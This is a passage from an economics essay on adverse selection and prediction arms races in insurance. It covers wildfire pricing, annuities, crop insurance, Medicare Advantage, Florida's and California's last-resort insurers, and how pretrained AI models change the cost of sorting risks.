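The pattern also appears with public estimates from the US Forest Service, which are cruder than CoreLogic's and treat all buildings as equally easy to burn. Allstate's prices still rose with estimated fire risk about 3.4 times as fast as State Farm's, compared with 3.2 times under CoreLogic's model, and Nationwide's rose about 4.1 times as fast, compared with 3.7. The gap between the houses Allstate won and lost grew to about 65% of the average loss. These results make it less likely that Allstate's and Nationwide's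 prices look too steep only because those insurers rely on a different fire model from CoreLogic's. They also answer much of the worry that State Farm looks well informed only because it uses CoreLogic's model.

Some insurers might need more capital or reinsurance to cover the same houses. A comparison of State Farm and Allstate showed little sign of this. The two companies paid out similar shares of their premiums in claims in 2022 (60% and 63%) and did similar shares of their business in hurricane-prone Florida (4% and 3.9%).

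Insurers also charge extra when they are unsure how likely a loss is. The paper concedes that it cannot rule out this explanation, but argues that insurers with fine classes would have to be much less averse to such uncertainty than the others. The argument is not fully convincing, because an insurer with a better model has less uncertainty to begin with, so two insurers equally averse to it could charge quite different amounts. The paper adds that this extra charge may itself be a response to the winner's curse, in which case the two explanations overlap.

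The wildfire evidence is therefore strong on how insurers set prices but weaker on which customers they end up with. According to the paper, its method could measure the gap exactly if an insurer gave researchers access to its customer records.

### When people in poor health are the good risks

With an annuity, a customer pays a lump sum and the insurer pays an income until the customer dies, so customers cost more the longer they live. A heavy smoker is therefore a high risk to a life insurer but a low risk to an annuity provider.

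In Britain, some insurers sell enhanced annuities, which pay a higher income to people whose health or habits are likely to shorten their lives. Suppose 100 people aged 65 each have £100,000 to spend on an annuity. Half are in poor health and will live 15 more years on average, and the other half will live 25. Leaving aside interest and expenses, an insurer that treats them all alike can pay each person £5,000 a year, because the group will live 20 more years on average.

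A rival now asks customers about their health and offers £6,000 a year to those in poor health. These customers cost the rival £90,000 each on average, so it makes £10,000 on each. If all 50 accept, the first insurer is left with only the longer-lived customers, who cost £125,000 each at the old income. It loses £25,000 on each until it cuts the income it offers to £4,000.

If the same 100 people wanted life insurance, the rival would try to attract the healthy half instead, so whether a customer is a worse risk depends on the contract.

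People in poor health have a good reason to tell an annuity provider, because doing so raises their income. A rival provider can therefore identify them by asking the right questions, without a secret model, much like the life insurers that offered discounts to non-smokers before their competitors did.

The example shows the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on how many buyers compare offers. Cohen and Siegelman's *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2010) cites a 2006 study by the economists Finkelstein and Poterba, which found that British annuity providers ignored customers' home addresses. Addresses helped to predict how long people would live, even after allowing for everything else the insurers observed. Finkelstein and Poterba suggest that the insurers feared a public backlash. They also found evidence that customers' choices of annuity varied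 with this information, as adverse selection would predict.

An insurer willing to set annuity prices by address could have offered higher incomes in places where people die younger, leaving its rivals with more of the long-lived customers.

### Why many tests find little adverse selection

Economists have tested for adverse selection many times and have often found little evidence of it. Cohen and Siegelman survey this work in car, life, annuity, long-term care, crop and health insurance. Most studies test the prediction that customers who know they are high-risk buy more cover. A typical study compares customers' claims with the amount of cover they chose, after allowing for everything the insurer knew about them. If those with more cover also claim more, customers may have known something about their risk that the insurer did not.

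The link between buying more cover and having more accidents appears in some markets and groups of policies but not in others. Cohen and Siegelman object to calling the evidence mixed, because they see no reason to expect the same result everywhere. Some customers know nothing useful about their own risk, and others fail to act on what they know. In some markets, insurers predict losses better than customers can. Cautious people may also buy more cover and have fewer accidents, which would hide or reverse the link.

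People with more cover may claim more for reasons other than adverse selection. They may take less care, and they can claim for small accidents that customers with a higher deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) have to pay for themselves. Some early car insurance studies also used less information than insurers had, so differences that insurers had already priced could be mistaken for customers' private knowledge.

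These studies test for informational adverse selection, in which customers know more than their insurer, and are not designed to detect the competitive kind. In the driver example, a rival had taken nearly all of the old insurer's low-risk drivers by the fourth year, leaving it with only five. But if the drivers did not know their own risk, the high-risk ones would have had no reason to buy more cover than the others, and a study of the insurer's records would find no link between cover and claims.

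Two of the survey's explanations for weak results, that customers know little about their own risk and that insurers predict it better, leave plenty of room for competitive adverse selection. But another explanation, that customers don't act on what they know about their risk, limits both kinds of adverse selection. Such customers may not compare prices either, which would make them hard for a rival to attract.

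Weak results in the survey therefore neither contradict nor support the Californian and Italian findings. Cohen and Siegelman also warn against assuming that adverse selection exists just because a theory predicts it, and recommend studying the particular market instead. By August 2007, more than 130 US court opinions had discussed adverse selection, and policymakers had relied mainly on theory.

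The same caution should apply when an insurer claims that better-informed rivals will take its good customers. The insurer's records would show which customers left and how much they had cost the insurer, and a regulator could ask to see those records.

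## Evidence that public programmes are left with worse risks

A private insurer that keeps attracting the worst risks can raise its price, turn people away or leave the market. A public programme can seldom do any of these quickly, because the law usually obliges it to accept everyone who qualifies, at a price set by a formula or a political decision. Anyone who sorts risks better than the formula can therefore leave the programme with the worse ones.

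A public programme can fill up with costly people even if nobody has sorted them, since its price may be too low or private insurers may have left for other reasons. Growth is therefore weak evidence of selection. The evidence is much better if the people a programme covers cost more than others whom its pricing rule treats the same. Records that allow this comparison exist for nineteenth-century British annuities, American crop insurance and Medicare, but there are hardly any for the last-resort home insurers of Florida and California.

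### Annuities on other people's lives

In 1808 the British Parliament passed the Life Annuity Act, which let investors swap government bonds for an income that lasted as long as a named person lived. The government worked out the income from that person's age, using a table of death rates from Northampton and adding a margin of 2%. It ignored the person's sex and health, and investors could name anyone.

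Investors looked for healthy people, bought annuities on their lives and sold shares in the income. The commissioners of Greenwich Hospital did much the same with their fittest pensioners. Rothschild (2007), in *Adverse Selection in Annuity Markets*, uses two official reports to measure the results. By January 1826 the government had sold 6,892 annuities, and the people named in them were on course to live longer than the Northampton table predicted, the men by an average of 0.6 years and the women by 1.5. This gap alone does not prove that buyers chose well, because the table may have overstated death rates in general.

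Later events provide better evidence. In 1823 Parliament hired John Finlaison to study how long the people named in annuities had lived, and in 1828–29 the government set new prices from his figures, with separate tables for men and women. Finlaison's tables fitted the early annuities almost exactly. The people named in later annuities lived longer than the tables predicted, and men picked by known speculators exceeded the predictions by the most.

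| People named | Number | Average age at death, predicted by new tables | Average age at death, observed or estimated | Extra remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculators' men, aged 59–64 | 353 | 74.8 | 77.7 | at least 23% |
| Speculators' men, aged 73–84 | 288 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 25% |
| Speculators' men, aged 85–92 | 34 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 94% |
| Other men, 1808–1850 | 5,542 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 7–11% |
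| Other women, 1808–1850 | 10,595 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 2–3% |

Ignoring interest, an annuity the government had priced to pay out £100 on a man in the oldest group would have paid about £194. Speculators favoured old men because Finlaison knew least about them. Early buyers had named few people over 75, so his death rates for old age came from people whom buyers had chosen when they were much younger. According to an 1853 history that Rothschild cites, speculators searched the countryside for healthy old men with valid birth certificates, and paid surgeons and pastors to keep them well.

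Annuities on the 675 men chosen by speculators paid out for about 1,450 more years in total than the new tables predicted, and those on the 16,137 other people for about 9,000 more, all at taxpayers' expense. Speculators gained far more extra years per person, but there were so many more ordinary buyers that they may have cost the government more. The comparison is rough, since speculators may have bought larger annuities on each life, and the second group includes any speculators whom officials failed to spot.

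This was informational adverse selection, though the best-informed buyers were professional investors who used their knowledge much as a rival insurer would. Rothschild cautions that the government may have known other relevant facts, such as a person's home town, and chosen not to use them in setting prices. The market also survived, with buyers naming about 268 women a year before 1826 and 241 a year afterwards, although the new tables had made annuities on women much more expensive.

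### American crop insurance

American farmers can insure against poor harvests or falls in revenue through a federal programme that private companies sell and service. The Department of Agriculture sets every premium and pays nearly 60% of it on average. A company that sells this cover in a state must sell it to every eligible farmer there. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Renegotiation of the Standard Reinsurance Agreement (SRA) for Federal Crop Insurance*, this rule exists to stop companies from picking the most profitable policies.

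Companies can still choose which risks to keep after they sell the policies. Within 30 days of the last date for buying cover, the company assigns each policy to one of three reinsurance funds, which determine how it shares gains and losses with the government. The company can keep most of the risk in the commercial fund, keeps very little in the assigned risk fund, and keeps an amount in between in the developmental fund. Under the 1998–2004 agreement, a company would gain or lose the following amounts on $100 of premiums for standard cover against poor harvests.

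| | Claims of $65 | Claims of $160 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial fund, company keeps all the premiums | gains $32.90 | loses $30.00 |
| Assigned risk fund, company keeps a fifth | gains $1.05 | loses $0.60 |

The government bears the rest in each case. A company therefore does best by putting the policies it expects to be profitable into the commercial fund and the others into the assigned risk fund. It also has more information than the Department of Agriculture had when setting premiums, which happens well in advance, sometimes by two years. The department bases premiums largely on the county's past losses, with adjustments for the farm. When the company chooses a fund, it can also look at the farmer's own claims and the season so far.

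Coble, Dismukes and Glauber (2005), in *Private Crop Insurers and the Reinsurance Fund Allocation Decision*, studied how companies allocated more than two million policies among reinsurance funds between 1998 and 2003. Dismukes and Glauber worked for the Department of Agriculture, the other party to the reinsurance agreement. Companies were more likely to use the assigned risk fund for farmers who had claimed more than their neighbours over the previous four years. From 2001 to 2003, the policies they put there paid out $1.20 in claims for every dollar of premium, against $0.85 for the rest. Claims on the assigned risk policies exceeded premiums by about $118 million, and the government bore nearly all of that loss.

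This is clear evidence of selection, but much of that selection needed little private knowledge. Coble and colleagues calculated what the companies would have earned from a crude rule that filled the assigned risk fund with whole counties, starting with those that had the worst records. The rule would have earned them $291 million over the three years, compared with the $311 million they actually made. Choosing farm by farm was therefore worth about $20 million, on premiums of $3.1 billion. The rest of their profit came from the lopsided terms of the agreement and from county records the government already held. A statistical model of each policy would have earned them $321 million, so the companies were not using all the information they had.

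Weather forecasts could, in principle, help insurers choose which policies to keep much more accurately. Ker and McGowan (2000), in *Weather-Based Adverse Selection and the U.S. Crop Insurance Program*, simulated an insurer making this choice for winter wheat policies in 55 Texas counties from 1978 to 1997. Before its autumn deadline, the insurer used summer temperatures in the Pacific, which signal El Niño and La Niña, to estimate losses. In one county in 1989, a La Niña year, the government's premium implied an expected loss of 0.57 bushels an acre, while the insurer's estimate was 3.63. If the insurer could have handed policies over to the government completely, then at a common level of cover it would have passed on about 14% of them, which paid out $2.59 per dollar of premium, and kept the rest, which paid out $0.92.

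Real companies do not seem to have done this, at least up to 2003. Coble and colleagues found that 89% of policies neither entered nor left the assigned risk fund from one year to the next, which suggests that companies paid little attention to the coming season. Bad weather early in the season often prevents planting or forces farmers to replant. Fewer than a fifth of the policies with claims for either were in the assigned risk fund. That is about what chance would produce, since the fund held about 18% of all premiums.

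Later data also point to selection in general. *Screening ability of private insurers in the federal crop insurance program* (Park, 2018) found significantly lower payouts in the funds where private insurers kept more of the risk, in both good and bad crop years.

Taxpayers, not farmers, pay for the transfer, because a company's choice of fund does not affect the farmer's premium or cover. Part of the cost is deliberate, since a company that cannot set its prices or refuse customers would probably not take part without some way to shed its worst policies. The government has since renegotiated the terms, so the dollar figures describe the early 2000s, not the present programme.

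### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Members can instead join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which Medicare pays a fixed sum per member. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that 55% of eligible people were in these plans in 2025, up from 37% in 2018.

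Medicare adjusts its payments to plans using a risk score for each member, based on age, other personal characteristics and diagnoses. Plans receive more for members with higher scores, so a plan gains little by enrolling only people with few diagnoses. The adjustment does not account for differences in cost between people with the same score.

Suppose two 75-year-old women have the same diagnoses and the same predicted cost of $12,000 a year. One avoids doctors and would cost traditional Medicare $10,000. The other sees specialists often and would cost $14,000. If both stay in traditional Medicare, Medicare spends $24,000 a year on them. If the first joins a private plan that Medicare pays $12,000 to cover her, Medicare spends $26,000, although neither woman's health has changed.

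The gap can then widen, because Medicare bases its payments to plans on the average cost of the people who remain in traditional Medicare in the same county, after adjusting for their scores. If every such pair in the county split the same way, that average would rise to $14,000, and Medicare would offer plans up to $14,000 for women who would have cost it $10,000.

To estimate the effect of selection, MedPAC studied people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan. It compared their costs in the year before they moved with what their scores predicted, allowed for the difference to shrink over time, and applied the results to members who had joined a plan from the start. It estimated that plan members in 2023 would have cost traditional Medicare 91% of the prediction. For 2026 it projects that selection will add 11%, or $57 billion, to what Medicare would have spent on the same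 people in the traditional programme.

The total overpayment is larger, at 14% or $76 billion. Another $22 billion comes from plans recording more diagnoses for their members than traditional Medicare would, which raises their risk scores. (Without selection and extra diagnoses, Medicare would be paying plans about $3 billion less than the same people would have cost it.) Medicare recently introduced a new risk model, partly to reduce the effect of extra diagnoses. The model has cut their contribution from about 10% in 2023 to a projected 4% in 2026, but the contribution of selection has stayed at 10% or 11%. A better score can make it harder for plans to exaggerate illness without doing much about the people whose costs it predicts badly.

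Insurers dispute the estimates. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (Becker's) quotes an industry statement that the estimates "do not accurately reflect Medicare Advantage spending". *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* (USC Schaeffer Center) describes industry-backed studies that aim to undermine such findings.

MedPAC's best answer is a check against the plans' own bids. If there were no selection or extra coding, the bids would imply that plans treat their members for 28% less than traditional Medicare. With MedPAC's corrections, the saving is 18%. Three recent studies put it between 12% and 16%. Two of them used small, unrepresentative samples and the third only partly adjusted for differences between members, but none found a saving near 28%. If those studies are right, MedPAC's corrections may be too small.

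It is much less clear who has the better information. MedPAC says that the causes of selection often cannot be separated. People who join private plans may be less inclined to seek care, while people with health problems that the score misses may stay in traditional Medicare because private plans restrict the choice of doctors or require approval before treatment. A plan could deliberately design its benefits to deter such people, but the same pattern would appear if the plan knew nothing about them and they made their own choices. The Medicare figures are thus strong evidence that the public programme keeps the worse risks, but weak evidence that private insurers predict better than it does.

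Taxpayers and all Medicare members help to pay for the overpayments to private plans. They add about $11 billion to premiums for Part B, which covers doctors' visits and other outpatient care, or about $175 a year for each member, including those in the traditional programme. Medicare pays private plans an average of $2,660 per member in 2026 to spend mainly on lower charges and extra benefits such as dental care, and the plans expect to use about a tenth of it for administration and profit. Much of the money therefore goes from taxpayers and people in traditional Medicare to members of private plans.

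### Florida's Citizens

Florida created Citizens Property Insurance Corporation in 2002 as its home insurer of last resort. Private insurers with the state regulator's approval can pick the Citizens policies they want and make those owners an offer. Since the state changed the law in 2022, owners have generally had to leave Citizens if the offer is no more than 20% above the Citizens price. Citizens had about 1.4 million policies at its peak in 2023 and fewer than a million by the end of 2024.

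Private insurers clearly have the opportunity to select here, because they can examine a policy before they take it and Citizens cannot hold on to the ones it would most like to keep. Crop insurers make a similar choice, except that here the customer also changes insurer. Companies presumably avoid houses on which they expect to lose money.

It is harder to say how much worse this leaves the remaining policies. The fall in numbers doesn't settle the question, because Citizens could shrink while the average risk of its remaining customers rose. Several Florida home insurers had failed and many of their customers had nowhere else to go, so Citizens' earlier growth was not mainly due to sorting. A proper test would compare later claims on the policies that companies took with claims on similar policies that they left.

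It is easier to see who would pay if Citizens ran out of money. It would first add a surcharge to its own customers' bills and then, if that were not enough, charge a levy on most other property and casualty insurance in the state, including car insurance. Floridians paid such a levy until 2015 for the hurricanes of 2005. A tenant who owns a car can therefore end up paying for storm damage to other people's homes.

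### California's FAIR Plan

State law makes every property insurer in California a member of the FAIR Plan, which is not a government body. The members share its profits and losses roughly in proportion to their market share. The plan had well under 200,000 residential policies in 2018 and more than three times as many by September 2025.

After the Palisades and Eaton fires struck Los Angeles in January 2025, California's FAIR Plan ran short of money. The next month it charged its member insurers $1 billion, its first assessment in about thirty years. The charge was divided by market share, so even insurers with no customers in the hills had to pay. Insurers could ask the regulator to let them recover half from their own customers through a temporary surcharge, so homeowners outside the hills could end up paying too.

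Some of the plan's customers also subsidise others. *Luxury Homes Are Raising Risks for California FAIR Plan* (Woody, 2026) reports a University of California, Berkeley study which found that expensive homes in wealthy areas account for a disproportionate share of the plan's exposure, while premiums weigh more heavily on middle-income households, even in places with moderate risk. The plan raised its rates by an average of 29.1% in October 2026, according to CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30% as homeowners seek wildfire insurance*.

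Woody also reports that nine of the state's more than 1,700 zip codes held $44 billion of the plan's exposure in September 2025, up 135% since 2022 and about 7% of the total. This concentration means a single fire could be very expensive, but the increase isn't evidence that the plan's mix of risks is getting worse, because the whole plan was growing fast in the same years.

#### Three causes that work together

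Better sorting, price regulation and rising hazard could each have driven people to the FAIR Plan. Proposition 103, which California's voters passed in 1988, gives the regulator the power to approve or refuse home insurance rates. Until the end of 2024, the rules also required insurers to base the wildfire part of their rates on past losses instead of computer models of future fires, and kept most reinsurance costs out of rates.

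The causes depend on one another, so the growth can't be divided into a fixed percentage for each. In the earlier example, houses that look alike have expected losses spread evenly between zero and $1,000, and the regulator caps the average price at $800. Suppose growing hazard then raises every expected loss by 70%, so the average goes from $500 to $850. The table gives the share of owners whom no ordinary insurer will cover.

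| | Average loss $500 | Average loss $850 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, with or without a well-informed insurer | none | none |
| Cap of $800, no well-informed insurer | none | all |
| Cap of $800, one well-informed insurer | 20% | 53% |

In this example the cap leaves owners without cover only when combined with better sorting or greater hazard. Better sorting leads insurers to refuse some owners at the lower hazard, but at the higher hazard it lets nearly half the owners keep cover, because an insurer that can recognise the safer houses can still afford to cover them at $800, while insurers that cannot all leave. Without a cap everyone finds cover, though some pay a great deal. In practice the FAIR Plan could grow even without a cap on other insurers, because some owners would choose it if its price were lower.

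Insurers got better at sorting risks at about the right time, and this probably explains a good deal about which houses ended up in the plan. The wildfire pricing study showed that insurers took up wildfire ratings during the 2010s, and that some used them to turn new customers away.

Sorting by risk does not explain why insurers also pulled back from safe houses. In May 2023 State Farm, which had far finer wildfire risk classes than the other five insurers in the pricing study, stopped taking new home insurance applications anywhere in California. An insurer that wanted only to avoid bad risks would have kept accepting good ones. Sorting alone also does not easily explain the low-risk urban properties that Bloomberg found in the plan. Their presence makes more sense if insurers thought their approved prices were too low at every level of risk, or did not want to hold more capital in the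 state.

Hazard clearly matters too. The plan grew after the very destructive fires of 2017 and 2018, which cost insurers heavily and led them to expect more. But those losses pushed people out of the ordinary market largely because approved prices were slow to rise. Rebuilding costs and reinsurance prices also rose in those years, and they would have had a similar effect even if fire risk had not changed.

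#### What the first fall in policies implies

California finished changing its insurance rules in 2024. Insurers may now use catastrophe models and count reinsurance costs when they set rates, and the state promises faster decisions. In return, insurers commit to writing more policies in areas with high wildfire risk. Insurance Journal reports that the number of residential policies in the FAIR Plan fell for the first time in October 2026, when 17,492 policies left the plan and about 12,500 were added. A year earlier, the plan was adding between 15,400 and 22,100 a month. California's insurance department attributes part of this shift to its new rules.

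If ordinary insurers are coming back, that is evidence that price regulation was an important part of the problem. Since 2024, the main change has been in the prices insurers can charge and how they can justify them. The danger of fire has not fallen, and insurers have not become worse at sorting risks.

One month is weak evidence, though. The FAIR Plan's 29.1% rate rise began in the same month, so some customers may have left because of the higher price, whatever other insurers were doing. A rate filing by Farmers, another large insurer, took effect only on September 15, and filings from Allstate and Liberty Mutual were still under review. If the new rules are the main cause, the fall should continue as these insurers begin to write more policies. The state's incoming insurance commissioner plans to review the rules, and reversing them would provide another test.

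The commitments also make the comparison harder to interpret, since insurers may be returning to risky areas partly because they have to. An insurer could meet its commitment by using its wildfire model to pick the safest houses in those areas. The FAIR Plan would then have fewer customers but a higher expected loss for each of them. Comparing the plan's modelled wildfire loss per policy before and after the insurers return would show whether this is happening.

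The best explanation on present evidence is that the FAIR Plan grew because approved prices lagged behind rising expected losses, and that better sorting was the main factor in which owners lost their cover first. The evidence for the price lag is stronger, because insurers also withdrew from low-risk houses and began to return after the rules changed.

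## When better prediction becomes an arms race, and what AI changes

Progressive, the first large American insurer to offer driving monitors, earned more in each state where it led, and most of that gain vanished once three or four rivals had followed. This might be ordinary competition, which leaves customers with something better, or it might be a prediction arms race. The arms-race account needs five things to be true:

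- A firm that predicts better than its rivals gains from doing so.
- Most of its gain comes out of other people's pockets.
- Its rivals have to match it.
- Once they all have, little remains except the cost.
- No firm can stop alone.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and in insurance some of them do.

### Knowledge that pays only its owner

Economists used to worry mainly that people invest too little in finding things out, because inventors cannot keep all the benefit of their discoveries. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described an incentive to invest too much, because people who know something early can profit by trading on it even when the knowledge doesn't benefit society as a whole.

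His example has two possible futures, which we can call a wet year and a dry year. Everyone in a community has 100 bushels of corn now. Next year each person will have 200 if it is wet, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is dry. People can trade promises of next year's corn. A bushel payable only in a wet year costs 0.3 bushels today, and a bushel payable only in a dry year costs 0.5.

Suppose one woman secretly learns that next year will be wet. She promises away the 80 bushels she would have in a dry year, knowing she won't have to deliver them, in exchange for 40 bushels today. She trades those 40 for 133 more wet-year bushels, so she ends up with 333 instead of 200. The people who traded with her will have 133 fewer between them. If everyone had heard the forecast, nobody would have bought dry-year corn, prices would have shifted, and each person would still have had 200 bushels. Hirshleifer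 concludes that the community should pay nothing for such a forecast.

The answer changes if people can act on the news. Suppose each person can give up one bushel today and get 2.5 more next year, but must choose in advance between a crop for wet years and a crop for dry ones. At the prices above, the dry-year crop is worth 1.25 bushels and the wet-year crop 0.75, so everyone plants for a dry year. A public forecast of rain would lead them all to switch and make the community richer. The woman with the secret forecast still plants for a dry year like her neighbours, because she can sell the promise of that harvest at the higher price, even though she knows it will fail.

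Both cases occur in insurance. When insurers learn to sort the 100 drivers in the earlier example, $16,000 a year moves from low-risk drivers' bills to high-risk drivers' bills and the number of accidents stays the same, as in the corn market without planting. A fire forecast that persuades an owner to clear brush is closer to the corn market with planting.

The available figures show both a transfer of profit from rivals and a real gain. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, used records of more than a million customers of one large American car insurer to estimate its monitoring programme's effect on the market. The insurer's profit rose by $7.90 a year for each driver in the market, while its competitors' fell by $6.20, so about four-fifths of its gain came from rivals. Drivers also gained, mostly because monitored people drove more carefully, and the net benefit to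 drivers and insurers together was $13.30.

In the wildfire example, the informed insurer earned $388 a year on each house in the group, all of it from customers, and its risk model prevented no fires.

The race among companies that develop AI models looks different. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a small improvement in a model's capability is worth 17% more to society than to the company that makes it, which implies that companies invest too little. Users get much of the benefit of a better chatbot, whereas a better risk score mainly changes what people pay. But the estimate holds rivals' strategies fixed, so it leaves out the pressure to keep up that drives an arms race.

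### Paying to sort one hundred drivers

The earlier driver example left out the cost of sorting drivers by risk. Borenstein's *The economics of costly risk sorting in competitive insurance markets* (1989) is an early study of how insurers decide whether to pay for sorting.

Suppose a test that identifies low-risk drivers costs $100 per applicant, all 100 drivers apply, and everyone must buy cover. An insurer that tests them spends $10,000. If it recovers this from the eighty low-risk drivers, they pay $625 each, $500 for claims and $125 for the tests. That is less than the $700 they would pay in a single pool, so they choose the insurer that tests. The twenty high-risk drivers pay $1,500 each.

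The drivers now pay a total of $80,000 a year for $70,000 of claims. Compared with the single pool, low-risk drivers save $6,000, high-risk drivers pay $16,000 more, and the $10,000 difference pays for testing. Competition would support the test at any cost up to $160 per applicant. At $160, low-risk drivers would save nothing by choosing the insurer that tests.

An insurer that stopped testing would have to charge everyone the same price. At $700 it would attract all twenty high-risk drivers and none of the low-risk ones, who can pay $625 elsewhere, so it would lose $800 on each customer. So no insurer in this example can stop alone, although all of them could stop together without losing anything.

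The low-risk drivers would object to such a truce because it would cost them $75 each. Insurers would be indifferent, since they break even either way. The comparison with an arms race between countries is a little misleading, because the insurers do the spending but high-risk customers bear the loss and have no say in whether it continues.

Restraint is possible without a law. British annuity providers ignored customers' addresses, but a single insurer willing to face public criticism could have ended that restraint.

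### Whether rivals have to match

The wildfire example shows that rivals in an arms race may have good reason not to follow, though most accounts assume they must.

Suppose two insurers in that market can afford the risk model, which costs $60 a year per house in the group. Each starts with a fifth of the customers, and many small insurers share the rest. If only one of the two buys the model, it earns $388 before paying for it and $328 after. If both buy, they compete prices down towards expected losses, so assume the margin is zero. The table shows one insurer's gain or loss per house in the group.

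| | Rival has no risk model | Rival has the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the model | gains $328 | loses $60 |
| Does not buy, if losing customers costs it nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Does not buy, if losing customers costs it $80 | $0 | loses $80 |

In the original example, insurers had no costs except claims, so an uninformed insurer could lose most of its customers without losing money. Once one insurer has bought the model, its rival does better not to buy it, because buying would cost $60 and bring in nothing. The two therefore compete to buy first.

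Now suppose that a shrinking insurer still has to pay for offices and staff that its old customers used to support, which costs $80 per house in the group. Matching the rival loses $60 and staying behind loses $80, so it buys the model. The arms race happens only because staying behind costs more than the model. Each insurer prefers to buy whatever the other does, and both end up $60 worse off than if neither had bought. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

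The main thing to measure is therefore how much firms lose by falling behind, and the evidence is mixed. Credit scores spread rapidly, as one would expect if firms that adopted them late suffered. But large insurers without driving monitors lost at most a few per cent of revenue, and some insurers in California and Italy have kept using cruder predictions than their rivals.

The pressure to match rivals can also weaken as more firms adopt better prediction tools. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models investors who decide whether to pay for a more powerful trading algorithm. As advanced algorithms spread, the benefit of upgrading falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's monetary units, because the public market price already reflects rivals' analysis. Copying a rival's analysis is usually harder for insurers, because they typically do not see a customer's other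 quotes before making their own. California is a partial exception, because a rival could presumably work out prices from insurers' public filings.

A firm may also prefer a model that differs from its competitor's, even if it is less accurate. *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies firms that sell predictions to users, where each user picks at random among the firms that predict correctly for them. Suppose two firms can each choose between two models. One is right for 80% of users, the other is right for 75%, and both are right for the same 65%. If both firms use the better model, each gets 40% of users. If one switches to the worse model, its share rises to 42.5% and the other firm's rises to 47.5%. The share of users who get a correct prediction from at least one firm rises from 80% to 90%.

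Low-risk insurance customers are a bit like these users, since they gain from an insurer that recognises them as low-risk. Insurers might do well by each becoming good at spotting a different kind of low-risk customer. High-risk customers, however, would rather have an insurer that underestimates their risk.

### What remains once everyone has matched

In the wildfire example, a second purchase of the model wastes the insurers' money but helps customers, who then pay little more on average than their expected losses, plus whatever the insurers recover of the $120 they now spend between them. Customers can therefore be better off when every insurer joins the race than when one wins it, though still worse off on average than if nobody had started. Information can also be useful by bringing low-risk owners back into a market they had left, as an earlier variant of the example showed, or by leading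 people to prevent losses.

In one case from finance, even less remains. Glode, Green and Lowery (2012) argue in *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* that banks hire so many experts to value complex securities because the experts protect them in bargaining.

Suppose a bank offers to sell a bond that is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. Neither side knows which, and the bond is worth $20 more to the buyer than to the bank. If the buyer has no experts, the bank asks $120, the bond's average value to the buyer, and keeps the whole gain from the trade. If the buyer has experts who can discover the true value 70% of the time before it has to answer, it will refuse to pay $120 whenever they find that the bond is worth $90. The bank does better by asking $110, which the buyer always accepts. The experts save the buyer $10, even though their findings never change whether it buys.

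The next day the two banks may swap roles. If both have experts, each gains $10 as a buyer and loses it as a seller, so the only net change is the salaries they pay. If experts cost $2 a deal, a bank earns an average of $10 a deal when neither side has them and $8 when both do. A bank that is alone in having experts earns $13 and its counterparty $5, so each bank earns more with experts whatever the other does. Glode and colleagues compare this to a divorce in which both sides hire the most expensive lawyers.

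They also find a cost beyond the wasted salaries. Suppose a crisis makes the bond worth either $70 or $130. The highest price that every buyer would accept is now only $90, which is too low for the seller. The seller does best by asking $150, which the buyer accepts only when its experts have found that the bond is worth $130. About two deals in three fail, and each failure loses the $20 gain. If neither bank had hired experts, the seller would have asked $120 and every deal would have gone through.

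The model assumes that expertise has no social value. Glode and colleagues say they made this assumption to isolate one incentive, not because they believe financial experts do nothing useful. The second cost has a rough parallel in home insurance. When fires become more destructive, the gap in risk widens between the safest and most dangerous houses that look alike to an insurer with crude information. That insurer has to base its price on the most dangerous houses, so the better its rivals' information, the more sharply it raises prices or the sooner it leaves the market.

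### What pretrained models make cheaper

Many of the AI models that insurers now consider are foundation models, which developers train on very large, varied datasets and then reuse for many tasks. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) reviews what they could do for insurers. Much of what it describes is potential, but some is based on tests with real insurance data.

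The main obstacle to fine risk classes has been a shortage of claims data. An insurer that wants to know whether an overhanging tree raises the cost of storm damage needs many claims from houses with and without such trees, and someone has to check photographs for the trees. A pretrained image model already recognises trees and roofs, so the insurer needs its claims only to learn how those features relate to losses. Blier-Wong and colleagues applied this approach to street-level photographs and improved predictions of how often houses would have claims for sewer backup and water damage. Another study used a language model to turn ordinary facts about policyholders into text and then into numbers for a standard pricing formula. This helped most when the insurer had few records to learn from.

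The evidence of gains is weaker for data that insurers already keep in tables, such as age, vehicle and postcode. Foundation models for tables do well on general tests, but insurance comparisons show no consistent advantage over boosted trees, an established method that combines many small decision rules. The new gains come mostly from pictures, text and sensor readings that insurers could not easily use before.

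Insurers can make some of these gains without taking customers from rivals or otherwise harming them, so spending on them falls outside the arms race. A language model can detect a worsening injury in an adjuster's note months before the bills arrive, which helps the insurer set aside enough money. Aerial images can show which insured buildings a storm has damaged before anyone inspects them.

For spending that sorts customers, cheaper models make arms races more common but each one less wasteful. In the table of two insurers, if the risk model costs $10 per house instead of $60, an insurer will match its rival even when falling behind would cost only $11. The two insurers together then waste $20 per house instead of $120. Whether total waste grows depends on how often a better model restarts the race.

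### Bought models and private data

A pretrained model should help small insurers most, because they have the fewest claims to learn from. If any insurer can buy the same model and satellite images, the gap between large and small insurers ought to narrow.

This assumes that the seller wants to sell to everyone. Hirshleifer noted that the owner of valuable foreknowledge could profit most by reselling it, if buyers could be persuaded that it was genuine. In the table above, where falling behind costs $80, a vendor that sells the risk model to both insurers can charge each up to $80, or $160 in all, even though the model benefits neither of them. Selling to only one could bring in more, because each insurer would pay up to $468 for the only copy, which would earn it $388 and spare it the $80 loss. Customers would then face the high prices that come with a single informed insurer.

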